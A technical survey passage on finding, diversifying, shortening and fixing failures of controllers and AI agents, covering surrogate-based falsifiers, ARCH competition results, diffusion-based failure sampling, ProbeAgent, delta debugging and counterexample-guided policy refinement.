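A falsifier can also run most of its search on a fast approximation of the system, known as a surrogate. ARIsTEO, a tool for models that take hours to simulate, fits a surrogate to a few runs of the original model. It searches the surrogate for failures and checks each one by simulating it on the original. If the original doesn't fail, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the surrogate and searches again.

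Synthify, the tool that Shi and colleagues developed, replaces only the controller. When PSY-TaLiRo made 50 searches on the simulated car, running the neural network took 409 of the 519 seconds. Synthify replaces the network with a simple formula:

steering = 0.207 · heading − 0.313 · distance − 0.272

To find the coefficients, it repeatedly tries random changes and moves towards those that bring the formula's output closer to the network's. Each search then goes as follows:

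1. Synthify picks one part of the safety requirement, such as "the car doesn't leave the road on the left".
2. It uses simulated annealing, with up to 100 steps per attempt, to find an input that breaks this sub-requirement when the formula controls the car.
3. It repeats the run with the real network, and reports a failure if the network fails too.
4. If the network doesn't fail, Synthify adjusts the coefficients to match the network better on that input.

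In step 1, Synthify picks a sub-requirement at random 90% of the time and otherwise picks the one with the lowest score so far. This rule, known as ε-greedy, prevents the search from spending all its time on the sub-requirement that is easiest to violate.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo's simulated annealing on eight systems with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They left out seven similar systems in which earlier experiments had never found a violation. They ran 50 searches with each tool on each system and averaged the results over ten repetitions. Synthify found a failure in every search.

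| System | Sub-requirements | PSY-TaLiRo: successful searches | PSY-TaLiRo: sub-requirements broken | Synthify: sub-requirements broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 8 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 98.6% |
| Pendulum | 4 | 0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Quadcopter | 4 | 99.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 96.2% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Lane keeping | 2 | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Four-car platoon | 14 | 42.0% | 7.1% | 76.4% |
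| Eight-car platoon | 30 | 0% | 0% | 81.0% |
| Oscillator | 1 | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | – | 54.5% | 35.3% | 83.9% |

The difference in success comes almost entirely from four systems, three of which PSY-TaLiRo never broke. On the five systems that both tools could break, PSY-TaLiRo took an average of 33.2 seconds to find a failure, 12.8 times as long as Synthify's 2.6 seconds. Most of this gap comes from the four-car platoon. Without it, PSY-TaLiRo averaged 9.2 seconds, about three times as long as Synthify's 3.0.

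Shi and colleagues also tested Synthify without the rule for choosing sub-requirements, changing nothing else. It still succeeded in every search, but it broke only 46.0% of the sub-requirements instead of 83.9%. The 50 searches took 78 seconds without the rule and 97 seconds with it, so the rule nearly doubled the number of sub-requirements broken and added about a quarter to the search time.

The formula only reduces the time spent running the network, since Synthify still simulates the car and the road at every step. That simulation took only 14% of PSY-TaLiRo's time in the example. In a detailed driving simulator, it might take 90%, so even a controller that ran instantly would save at most a tenth of the total. A surrogate for the whole system, as in ARIsTEO, makes more sense in that case.

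### Marking failing regions with a decision tree

FlexiFal, the tool that Kundu and colleagues developed, includes a method that predicts the score with a decision tree:

1. Simulate a number of random inputs and record the score of each run.
2. Train a tree that splits the inputs by simple conditions, such as "the initial roll angle is below 0.7". Each leaf predicts the average score of the runs that end up in it.
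3. Pick the leaves with a negative prediction or, if there are none, those with the prediction closest to zero.
4. Collect the conditions on the path from each leaf to the top of the tree. Together they describe a region of inputs that are likely to fail.
5. Simulate random inputs from that region. If they don't produce enough failures, add the results to the data and train a new tree.

The tree method found violations of 33 of 37 requirements. FlexiFal's other method, which uses a neural network as the surrogate, found violations of 14, partly because it can't handle requirements with complicated timing.

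Finding many failures with the tree takes little more work than finding one. For a fighter jet's ground-collision avoidance system, finding the first failure took 400 simulations and 513 seconds, while finding 50 took 500 simulations and 650 seconds in total. The other 49 took about two simulations each because many inputs in a marked region fail.

Failures from the same leaf may be near-copies because they all meet the same conditions. Kundu and colleagues count failures without measuring how much they differ, so fifty crashes from one leaf could easily belong to a single failure mode. A search for variety could take two or three failures from each leaf and use the remaining simulations to look for new leaves, but this would lose much of the saving.

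### The ARCH falsification results

The ARCH competition, whose results for neural network verifiers appear in the previous section, also has a category for falsifiers. In both 2025 and 2026, each tool had ten attempts at each requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Seven tools took part in 2025, and *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) covers eight. Neither year's report names a winner, because no tool was clearly better than all the others. The tools also didn't all attempt the same requirements, and some needed tuning for each requirement.

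Many of the requirements are easy to break, even without guidance from the score. In 2026, random search broke 15 of the 29 requirements with a fixed input format in all ten attempts.

On other requirements, the choice of search method makes a large difference. One requires a car's speed to stay below 120 for 20 seconds. Random search used 15,000 simulations over its ten attempts without finding a violation. ConBO-LS succeeded in five of ten attempts, with an average of 1,132 simulations. CRLFal, which trains a reinforcement learning agent to cause the failure, succeeded every time, with an average of 31. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, found a violation on the first simulation in all ten attempts. Its prompts include the names of the signals, such as "throttle" and "brake", so the model could infer that full throttle is worth trying.

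This kind of background knowledge doesn't always help. For a requirement about how long the car stays in fourth gear, GLLMPro needed an average of 161 simulations, compared with 48 for random search.

In 2025, FReaK was the only tool that found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network. It succeeded in all ten attempts, using 45 simulations on average. FReaK fits a linear surrogate to the system and solves for the surrogate's worst run. It didn't take part in 2026, and no tool found a violation of this requirement that year, although the system hadn't changed. For one of the synthetic benchmarks that the organisers added in 2025, no tool found a violation in either year.

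Average simulation counts can also mislead because they leave out failed attempts. In 2026, the tool ATheNA succeeded in three of ten attempts to violate a requirement on the gaps between five cars, averaging 47 simulations per successful attempt. Random search succeeded in six of ten, averaging 397. If we add 1,500 simulations for each failed attempt, ATheNA used about 3,550 simulations per success and random search about 1,400.

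The competition doesn't measure variety, since each attempt ends at the first violation. GLLMPro rejects proposals it has already tried, but only if they match to 14 digits. A search that continued past the first failure could therefore propose near-copies of it.

### Why a search keeps finding the same failure

If a search always moves towards a lower score, as gradient search for certificate violations does, its starting point determines which failure it finds. Suppose a car can start anywhere along a 10-metre line, with one failure at 2 metres and another at 9.8. If the score falls towards the first failure from every start below 9 metres, 90% of random starts lead there. Ten searches from random starts would then have a 35% chance of missing the second failure.

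When a requirement has several parts, taking the lowest score makes this worse, because the search receives information only about the part currently closest to failing. In the four-car platoon, PSY-TaLiRo broke an average of only one of 14 sub-requirements, even though 42% of its searches succeeded. Differences in units can have the same effect, because a part with small numbers hides the others. ForeSee, another tool in the competition, avoids comparing the parts by choosing which ones to score and then searching for a violation of those.

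Other methods settle on one failure mode because of how they represent promising inputs. The cross-entropy method draws inputs from a bell curve, keeps those with the lowest scores, fits a new bell curve to them and repeats. If the failures form two groups with safe inputs in between, a single bell curve can cover both groups only by covering the safe inputs too. That wastes many draws on safe runs, so the method tends to concentrate on one group.

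### Sampling from the distribution of failures

Instead of looking for the lowest score, we can try to draw failures at random, each as often as it would occur in normal use. If p(x) is the probability of input x, the distribution of failures is

p(x | failure) ∝ p(x) if x leads to a failure, and 0 otherwise

A method that samples correctly from this distribution will eventually return every failure mode, because none has a probability of zero.

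Markov chain Monte Carlo samples failing inputs through a long series of small changes. It starts at a failing input x and proposes a nearby input x′. If x′ is safe, the chain stays at x. If x′ fails, the chain moves there with probability p(x′)/p(x), or with certainty if x′ is more probable than x. In the long run, the chain visits each failing input it can reach with a frequency proportional to that input's probability.

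The chain may not reach every failure mode. Suppose the strength of a gust follows a standard normal distribution, and the car fails if the gust's strength is at least 3 in either direction. The chain accepts a proposed move from 3.0 to 3.2 with 54% probability and always accepts the reverse move. But if it changes the gust by at most 0.5 at a time, it can never get from 3 to −3, because it would have to pass through safe inputs, which it rejects. It stays in one failure mode, as an optimiser does. We can start several chains from different failures, or accept near-failures at first and gradually tighten the condition. Both remedies need more simulations, in addition to the one already required for each proposed move.

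A diffusion model avoids the small steps by learning to generate whole inputs. Training gradually adds noise to example inputs until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo each addition. The network can then turn fresh noise into new inputs, and different noise can lead to different failure modes.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to an automated car that meets another vehicle at a simulated intersection. The car measures the other vehicle's relative position and velocity 23 times, with some error. Each input is a sequence of 92 measurement errors, and its score is the smallest distance between the vehicles. Random errors hardly ever cause a crash, so there are no examples to train on at first. The method therefore generates inputs, simulates them and trains on those whose scores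 are among the lowest 10%. With each round, the generated inputs bring the vehicles closer together, until they crash.

To find out what the true distribution looks like, Wang and colleagues also ran about 771 million random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks, which produced 5,020 crashes. They then compared the generated crashes with the true ones using two measures. For both, we can imagine a ball around each true crash that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other true crashes:

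- Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated crash. It shows how much of the true variety the method finds.
- Density is the average number of balls that a generated crash falls into, divided by k. It is high if the generated crashes are of common types, and it can exceed 1.

The next table compares the diffusion model with the cross-entropy method (CEM). The crash rate is the share of simulations that end in a crash.

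| Other vehicle comes from | Crash rate: random | Crash rate: CEM | Crash rate: diffusion | Density: CEM | Density: diffusion | Coverage: CEM | Coverage: diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.00015% | 0% | 21.3% | – | 0.90 | – | 0.80 |
| North | 0.076% | 1.30% | 0.48% | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.69% | 0.94% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.38% | 1.60% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

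The diffusion model had higher density and coverage in every scenario, although in the west it missed more than half of the true variety. In the south, a random search with the ARCH limit of 1,500 simulations would have a 0.2% chance of finding a crash. The cross-entropy method found none there, while about one in five of the diffusion model's inputs caused a crash.

In the north, the diffusion model found more varied crashes but needed about 208 simulations per crash, compared with about 77 for the cross-entropy method. Wang and colleagues explain that a model which tries less likely types of failure will also produce more safe runs. With 1,000 simulations, we would get about 5 crashes from the diffusion model and 13 from the cross-entropy method. We can't tell from the coverage figures which of these small sets would be more varied, because Wang and colleagues used more than 1,000 of the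 diffusion model's crashes to calculate its coverage in each scenario.

The two methods also had different training times. The cross-entropy method took about 32 hours per scenario, while the diffusion model took between 16 hours in the south and 90 in the north. Longer training could therefore explain some of the difference in the north, but not the results in the south, west and east.

Even perfect sampling does not guarantee a varied set of failures when the sample is small. A failure mode that accounts for 1% of all failures has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 sampled failures. If we want to see each failure mode once, sampling in proportion to probability wastes most of the runs on repeats of the common ones.

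### Measures of variety

Researchers use at least five measures of variety, and each requires different information.

| Measure | What it requires | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | The inputs | Nearly equal inputs can lead to very different failures. |
| Distance between runs | Recorded runs and a way to compare them | Long stretches before the failure can outweigh the failure itself. |
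| Number of clusters | A measure of similarity and a threshold | The threshold can determine the number. |
| Sub-requirements broken | A requirement with several parts | One part can fail for several unrelated reasons. |
| Coverage of the true failure distribution | A large sample of true failures | A small sample of true failures can itself miss rare types. |

The last measure can't be computed for a slow simulator, because anyone who could run the simulator enough times to collect the sample wouldn't need the search. But it is useful for comparing methods on a fast simulator before applying them to a slow one.

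The number of broken sub-requirements is easy to calculate but coarse. The oscillator in Shi and colleagues' experiments has only one sub-requirement, so the first failure gives 100% coverage. Synthify found an average of 471 failures on it in ten minutes, and coverage would be 100% whether those failures were varied or nearly identical.

Two measures can also rank the same sets of failures in opposite orders. Suppose a car must not drift more than 2 metres to the left or right of the centreline. The input is its starting position, with negative numbers on the left, and we have two sets of two failures each:

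| | Set P | Set Q |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | 0.9 m and 1.7 m | −0.1 m and 0.1 m |
| Final positions | 2.1 m and 2.3 m | −2.1 m and 2.1 m |
| Distance between inputs | 0.8 m | 0.2 m |
| Distance between final positions | 0.2 m | 4.2 m |
| Sub-requirements broken | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

P is four times as varied as Q when measured by distance between inputs, but Q is more varied when measured by distance between final positions or by sub-requirements. None of these measures shows whether the failures have different causes. If the controller steers too hard whenever the car is almost centred, both failures in Q come from that fault, and one repair could remove both. The failures in P might need two repairs, even though the car leaves the road on the same side in both cases.

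### Looking for distinct failure modes in AI agents

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) groups failures by cause. It tests AI agents, which are language models that use surrounding software to carry out tasks such as editing code or analysing data. These tasks have no violation score because a checking program reports only whether the agent passed.

The aim is to find as many distinct failure modes as possible within a test budget:

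maximise the expected number of failure modes, subject to total cost ≤ B

The cost includes building and checking the tests as well as running the agent. ProbeAgent works in three stages:

1. It builds a new test from an existing benchmark task and checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate AI reviewer looks for shortcuts and missing instructions. If the agent fails the test, a language model proposes a cause.
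2. It builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the setting. For example, if the agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result.
3. It groups failures with similar causes and writes a description of each group.

ProbeAgent divides its budget by alternating between new tasks and siblings. When it finds a new type of failure, it tries to build three sibling tasks, and after three attempts in a row it returns to new tasks. It then picks the category with the fewest valid tests so far, so that one productive category doesn't use up the whole budget.

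Much of the work is in building valid tests. In 1,451 rounds of building, the automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and the reviewer rejected another 638. The most common fault was that an agent could pass without doing the intended task. Testing a simulated car requires little of this work because the simulator and the requirement stay the same from run to run.

Huang and colleagues tested 22 combinations of language model and software and collected 1,244 failures in 565 groups. ProbeAgent described 536 of them. The groups separate failures that look alike from the outside. In a comparison on 961 of the failures, a fixed list of eight categories put 264 under "incomplete work", while ProbeAgent spread those 264 over 163 groups. Some agents had planned an action but not carried it out, and others had kept researching without writing the file. Two human judges accepted an average of 90%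 of the descriptions ProbeAgent had assigned to 30 sampled failures, and rejected 83% of similar but wrong descriptions.

The number of groups depends heavily on the grouping rule. ProbeAgent first links pairs of failures with similar causes. These links can form chains where A resembles B and B resembles C, but A and C have little in common. ProbeAgent therefore splits a group unless its members are, on average, more similar to each other than any of them is to a failure outside the group. When Huang and colleagues removed this splitting rule, the 961 failures fell into 23 groups instead of 505, and one group contained 650 of them. The descriptions also became less accurate, with agreement on new failures falling from 91.8% to 78.0%.

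Any method that maximises the number of failure modes can therefore raise its result by splitting groups more finely. Huang and colleagues require comparisons of search methods to use the same grouping settings, but their main experiments compare ways of grouping failures, not search methods with equal budgets. The 565 groups show that the agents fail in many ways, but they don't show that ProbeAgent's search finds more of these ways than randomly chosen tests would.

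The sibling tasks test more strictly whether a failure mode is real. ProbeAgent attributes a failure to the agent's general behaviour if the same error recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three. Of 239 proposed causes, 119 reached this stage before the search budget ran out, and 94 had enough siblings to be judged. The error met the criterion in 20 cases, recurred less often in 26 and never recurred in 48. About half of the causes judged may therefore be specific to the original task, and a count based on single failures would have included them.

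## Shortening a failure after it has been found

A falsifier returns a whole scenario, and most of it may have nothing to do with the failure. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, study a program that assigns elevators to passengers. One of their failing scenarios is a full day of traffic with 6,558 passengers, and perhaps only a few of them contribute to the failure. We can find out which ones by leaving some out and simulating the rest, but every attempt takes another run, so the order in which we remove passengers affects how many runs we need.

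### Delta debugging

The standard algorithm for this is delta debugging, which comes from software testing. In Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, a web browser crashed after 95 user actions, and the algorithm reduced them to three. Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, describe it as follows:

1. Split the scenario into two parts and simulate each part alone. If one still fails, keep only that part and start again.
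2. If neither fails, leave out one part at a time and simulate everything else, which is called the complement. If a complement still fails, keep it and continue with its parts.
3. If no part and no complement fails, split each part in half and repeat both kinds of test.
4. Stop when every part is a single event and the failure disappears whichever one we leave out.

Suppose a scenario has eight events, and the car crashes whenever events 3 and 6 both occur. If we keep a record of the results so that we never simulate the same events twice, the algorithm takes 16 runs:

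| Runs | Events simulated | Crash? | Events kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1234, 5678 | No | 12345678 |
| 3–6 | 12, 34, 56, 78 | No | 12345678 |
| 7 | 345678 | Yes | 345678 |
| 8 | 3478 | No | 345678 |
| 9 | 3456 | Yes | 3456 |
| 10–13 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | No | 3456 |
| 14 | 456 | No | 3456 |
| 15 | 356 | Yes | 356 |
| 16 | 36 | Yes | 36 |

Without the record, it would take 34 runs. The number of runs also depends on where the important events are. If they were events 1 and 2, the first two runs would isolate them and two more would show that neither causes the crash alone.

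Removing one event at a time is quicker for a scenario this short. It takes eight runs, plus two to confirm that both remaining events still matter. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a method that removes other vehicles from a driving scenario in this way. Delta debugging is quicker when the scenario is long and few events matter. It needed 39 runs for the 95 browser actions, fewer than it would take to remove each action once. For n events, the number of runs ranges from about log₂ n to n² + 3n, so a thousand events could take anywhere from about ten runs to about a million. Later variants try to avoid unpromising splits. Probabilistic delta debugging, which *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) calls the state of the art, estimates how likely each element is to matter.

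### Minimal but not smallest

Delta debugging guarantees a 1-minimal result, so the failure disappears if we remove any single element. A smaller failure may still exist, because removing two elements at once can preserve the failure even when removing either one alone does not.

Suppose a car crashes into a lorry at a junction, and the scenario lists a headwind, the lorry, a tailwind and a patch of ice, in that order. The headwind delays the car, the tailwind makes up the lost time, and the car can't stop on the ice. If we remove only one of the winds, the car arrives too early or too late to hit the lorry. Removing the lorry or the ice also prevents the crash. The scenario is therefore 1-minimal, but the lorry and the ice alone would be enough to cause the crash, because the car arrives at the same time with neither wind as with both. Delta debugging returns all four events after ten runs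 without ever trying just the lorry and the ice. If the list had started with the two winds, it would have found this pair on the second run.

A scenario can also contain several separate causes of the same failure. Which one we find depends on the order in which we remove parts of the scenario, just as it depends on the order in which we delete transitions from a probabilistic model. To be sure of finding the smallest cause, we may have to try every combination of parts.

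*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) measures how many runs it takes to find the smallest set of obstacles that reproduces a crash, using a simulated car with a neural network controller. With 15 obstacles on the track, the smallest set had a median of three obstacles, and an exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 runs. The paper's faster method uses 200 runs with randomly removed obstacles to estimate which obstacles matter most, adds obstacles in that order until the crash returns, and then searches only among those for a smaller set. This took 399 runs and found a set of the smallest size in every case. Without the final search it took 207 runs, but the sets had a median of 7.5 obstacles. With only six obstacles on the track, the exhaustive search took fewer runs than the faster method, 64 compared with 237.

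### Why controllers are harder to debug than programs

Delta debugging can keep events that didn't cause the failure, because deleting one event from a driving scenario can change what happens later. If we delete a gust of wind, the controller steers differently from that moment on, and the car may be several metres away when a cyclist appears ten seconds later. The crash then disappears, so delta debugging keeps the gust even though it didn't cause the crash. This problem doesn't arise when we delete a line from a web page, because the other lines stay the same.

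The car may also crash in a different way. Elimelech and colleagues show a run in which removing one obstacle makes the car hit another, so they count a crash as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle. *VERSE* (2026) applies a similar rule to AI agents. In one example, an agent took 103 steps and failed 14 tests. Two shortened versions, with 8 and 12 steps, failed only five of those tests, so the method rejected both.

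One way to shorten a failing run is to cut only its ends. We can drop everything after the failure, and we can skip the beginning if the simulator can start from a recorded state. Valle and colleagues illustrate this with a wheeled robot that leaves its track at the 17th of 20 recorded points. They discard the last three points and start halfway, at point 9. The robot still leaves the track, so they try starting at point 13, where it fails again, and then at point 15, where it doesn't. It also fails when started at point 14, so the shortened run has four points instead of 20. The recorded state must include everything that affects the failure, such as the robot's heading as well as its position.

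Randomness is harder to avoid. In the example with eight events, four of the 16 runs have to show the crash. If events 3 and 6 cause a crash only half the time, the chance of seeing all four is 1 in 16. Each time a crash fails to appear, the algorithm may treat the events it just removed as essential. Simulating each candidate 30 times would make this mistake very unlikely, but would increase the number of runs from 16 to 480.

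### Shortening failures that happen only sometimes

Valle and colleagues tested three algorithms on the elevator program, the wheeled robot and a robot arm. The elevator program makes random choices, and the wheeled robot's simulator and communications vary in their timing. The arm's controller, the AI model GR00T N1.7, turns random noise into movements.

Since a scenario can fail in several ways, they first run the original 30 times, group the failures and pick the largest group as the target. They accept a shortened candidate if the original's odds of producing the target failure are at most 1.68 times the candidate's. For example, if the original produces it in 15 of 30 runs, the candidate must do so in at least 12. They also compare details of the failures, such as where the robot leaves the track, and reject the candidate if a statistical test finds a difference. When few runs fail,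 this test can easily miss a real difference.

The algorithms differ in when they make these checks:

- The baseline runs every candidate 30 times before it continues.
- The optimised version runs each candidate once and keeps shortening while the failure appears. If the failure doesn't appear, or there is nothing left to cut, it makes the full check and goes back to a longer candidate if necessary.
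- The environment-aware version also looks for a calm moment before the failure, such as one when all the elevators are standing still, and tries to start there.

The optimised version had a lower median time than the baseline in every elevator and wheeled-robot scenario. Across all three systems, the difference was statistically significant in 6 of 14 scenarios, mostly those with long runs. Looking for calm moments saved time on one of the arm's tasks but added an average of 43 minutes on one elevator scenario.

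The next table gives the range of averages for the environment-aware version with 30 runs per check. The reduction is the proportion by which the method shortened the time to failure.

| System | Time to shorten one failure | Reduction | Failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators, six scenarios | 1.7–3.6 hours | 83–96% | 95–100% |
| Wheeled robot, three circuits | 3.3–6.8 hours | 60–84% | 93–100% |
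| Robot arm, three tasks | 5–10 minutes | 93% | 75–99% |

The arm's reduction is the same for every task because the method always reached the minimum number of actions it allows.

More repetition did not reliably give better results. On one of the robot's circuits, the averages over five attempts were:

| Runs per check | Time | Reduction | Failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 hours | 51% | 56% |
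| 20 | 4.2 hours | 41% | 79% |
| 30 | 3.3 hours | 78% | 100% |
| 40 | 12.1 hours | 33% | 96% |

Ten runs per check were too few here, but on the elevators they usually took the least time and achieved similar reductions. Valle and colleagues also tried 50 runs but gave up because shortening a single failure could take more than 24 hours.

The shortened scenarios failed more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that a shorter run leaves less time for chance events to interfere. However, their acceptance rule would produce some of this increase by itself, since it rejects candidates that fail much less often but accepts any that fail more often. The shortened run may also start in the losing set, which would make it perfectly reproducible but useless for training. Their measurements are consistent with all three explanations.

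### When shortening pays for itself

Suppose a failing run has L steps, and we can cut it to l steps by spending T steps on shortening. Replaying the original R times takes R · L steps. Shortening it first and then replaying it takes T + R · l. The second total is lower only if

R > T / (L − l)

For example, let L be 200 and l be 50. If delta debugging takes 16 runs of 100 steps on average, T is 1,600, and shortening saves steps overall from the 11th replay. If we simulate every candidate 30 times, T is 48,000, and shortening saves steps only after more than 320 replays. Ji and Filieri replay each of their counterexamples 50 or 100 times, which would justify simulating each candidate once, but not 30 times.

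In one of the elevator scenarios, reproducing the original failure took at least 200 seconds. The shortened version cut this by 93%, saving at least 186 seconds per replay. Shortening took 6,244 seconds with 30 runs per check, so we estimate that it saves time overall after at most 34 replays. With ten runs per check, shortening took 2,509 seconds, which lowers this to 14 replays.

If the failure is random, we should count the steps needed to see it once. Suppose the original run of 200 steps fails half the time and the shortened run of 50 steps always fails. Seeing one failure takes 400 steps on average before shortening and 50 afterwards. If the shortening itself took 48,000 steps, it saves steps overall once we have reproduced the failure 138 times. Comparing only the lengths of the two runs would put that point at 321 replays.

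A good guess can take much less work than a systematic search. In *VERSE*, a supervisor proposes which of an agent's steps to keep, and a replay checks the proposal. The median failed run shrank from 129 steps to 8, and most of the accepted proposals were the first ones tried. When the first proposal succeeds, checking it takes 8 steps and the next replay saves 121, not counting the work of making the proposal.

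The rule covers only replay time. If an engineer has to read the run, shortening it may be worthwhile even if nobody replays it. But a controller may stop failing in the scenario after a few replays, in which case shortening saves less time than expected.

### The smallest change that averts a failure

A shortened scenario is enough to reproduce the failure, but removing one of its elements from the original scenario may not prevent the failure. In an example from *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026), a car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 alone reproduce the crash, and so do obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 from the full scene does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place, but removing both 1 and 3 does.

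Yaacov and colleagues' method uses a third of its simulation runs to find small sets of obstacles, excluding the one the car hits, whose removal averts the crash. It uses the rest to move the obstacles in these sets at random, and returns the successful scene closest to the original. They compared it with random changes to the whole scene and with DeCaF, which learns from passing and failing examples where to search. The comparison used 15 tracks in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles and budgets of 100 to 400 runs.

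With 19 obstacles and 400 runs, the average distance from the original scene across the 15 tracks was 0.28 for their method, 0.44 for DeCaF and 0.79 for random changes. These figures include only crashes that all three methods averted. Across all numbers of obstacles, their method came closer than DeCaF in 74 of 75 comparisons. With fewer runs, the two were about equal. As the number of runs grew, their method found closer scenes on almost every track, while DeCaF sometimes did worse. Using few runs can therefore make a failure look harder to avert than it is, since the closest scene found is only an upper limit on the smallest change needed.

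Distance can also help shorten a failure. In an example from Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, removing any one of five obstacles averts a crash, so removal alone can't show which to keep. But smaller shifts are enough to avert the crash when they involve three of the five, and these three alone reproduce it. On both simulators, ranking obstacles by distance instead of by removal reduced the number of runs needed to find a minimal failing set.

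We can also leave the scene unchanged and look for different actions. *ACTER* (2024) starts a few steps before the failure and searches for a sequence of actions that avoids it. Unlike moving an obstacle, this shows what the controller could have done differently. The search could also help decide where to cut a run. If a thorough search finds no safe sequence from the first state of the shortened run, that run probably starts too late.

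## Correcting a controller with its counterexamples

A counterexample shows what a controller should not do, but correcting the controller also requires a replacement action. If a car coasts into an obstacle, the failing run doesn't show whether the controller should have braked, steered away or slowed down earlier. Ji and Filieri leave the choice to the controller, which learns to avoid the failing actions and finds replacements when it returns to the real environment. Other methods take the replacement from an expert, a second policy, a search or a verifier. The methods also differ in how much of the controller they change, which largely determines what other behavior they break.

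### Counterexamples as negative demonstrations

In apprenticeship learning, the learner watches an expert and tries to work out what reward the expert is maximising. It assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as closeness to the goal. It estimates the weights and then computes the best policy for the resulting reward.

Experts rarely demonstrate failures, so a controller that learns from them may not learn what to avoid. Zhou and Li (2017) give an example in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*. On a grid of 64 cells, their expert's policy has a 24.6% probability of entering an unsafe cell, but none of the 10,000 demonstrations they gave the learner entered one. The learner found out where the goal was but treated unsafe cells like any others, and its policy entered one with probability 82.6%.

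Their method adds counterexamples as demonstrations of what to avoid. A model checker tests each new policy. If the policy breaks the bound, a second tool returns a minimal counterexample in the form of a set of failing runs. Let μ be the list of feature totals that a policy or a set of runs accumulates on average, with later steps counting for less. The learner then chooses weights ω, with a length of at most 1, to maximise

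k · ω·(μ_expert − μ_policy) + (1 − k) · ω·(μ_safe − μ_counterexample)

The first term favours weights under which the expert outperforms the safe policies found so far. The second favours weights under which those safe policies outperform the counterexamples. When there are several policies or counterexamples, the formula uses those with the smallest difference.

The number k sets the balance. It starts at 1, which gives ordinary apprenticeship learning, and falls towards a lower limit each time the new policy is unsafe. When a policy is safe, the lower limit rises to the current value of k, and k returns to 1.

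Suppose there are two features, one for the goal and one for unsafe cells. The expert's totals are (1, 0), the only safe policy so far stays where it is and has (0, 0), and the counterexample has (0, 1). The best weights are then proportional to (k, −(1 − k)). With k = 1 they are (1, 0), so unsafe cells carry no penalty. With k = 0.5 they are (0.71, −0.71), and with k = 0.25 they are (0.32, −0.95).

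Small counterexamples do little to help correct a controller, because each one enters the formula as a single list of averages, however many runs it contains. Generating the counterexample took only 1.6 of the 57 seconds in a round on a grid with 4,096 states, so speeding up this step would save little time. A minimal counterexample also contains only the most probable failing runs, so its averages may leave out a rarer failure mode.

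If the user supplies a safe starting policy, the method always ends and returns a safe policy at least as close to the expert as the starting one. It may return the starting policy itself. The next table shows the results on two standard control tasks. In the second task, a car has to reach a hilltop within 66 steps without speeding near the edges.

| Task and permitted failure probability | Actual failure probability | Performance |
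|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, no counterexamples | 49.1% | Pole stays up for 165 steps |
| Cart-pole, 30% | 17.2% | 121 steps |
| Cart-pole, 10% | 7.2% | 136 steps |
| Cart-pole, 5% | 0.04% | 83 steps |
| Mountain car, no counterexamples | 69.2% | Reaches the top in 54 steps |
| Mountain car, 50% | 47.2% | 55 steps |
| Mountain car, 30% | 18.9% | 64 steps |
| Mountain car, 20% | 4.9% | Never reaches the top |

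Strict bounds reduce performance a lot. The method also misses better policies. In cart-pole, the policy it found for the 10% bound also satisfies the 30% bound, and it is safer and performs better than the policy found for the 30% bound. The failure probabilities come from a model that Zhou and Li built from sampled data, so the guarantee covers that model and not the simulator.

### Updating the policy near the failure

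Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, start from a controller that already earns a high reward and try to change it only where it fails. Their search runs up to 200 tests and removes areas it has already explored, so it finds many failures. In each failing run, they locate the first state where the controller's action breaks the requirement. They then train a second policy from the states before that point, with a penalty for violations.

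The second policy supplies the corrections. For each action a that it takes in a state s on a corrected run, the update changes the controller to increase

min(r, 1 + ε), where r = π_controller(a | s) / π_second(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Suppose the second policy brakes with probability 0.8 and the controller brakes with probability 0.1. Then r is 0.125, and the update makes the controller more likely to brake. With ε = 0.2, the update stops increasing that probability once it reaches 0.96.

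The formula comes from PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small by dividing by the controller's own earlier probability. Dividing by the second policy's probability instead removes that protection. The change is local only because the update uses states from corrected runs, but changing the network's weights also affects what the controller does in other states.

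Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta compared this update with two ways of training a new controller. The table shows how many failures the search found in each controller. The figures for the original are averages over 20 searches.

| System | Original | New, counterexamples only | New, ordinary runs and counterexamples | Local update | Training steps: new, both kinds of run | Training steps: second policy and update |
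|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 174 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 1 million | 230,000 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 102 | 0 | 0 or 89 | 1.8 million | 870,000 |
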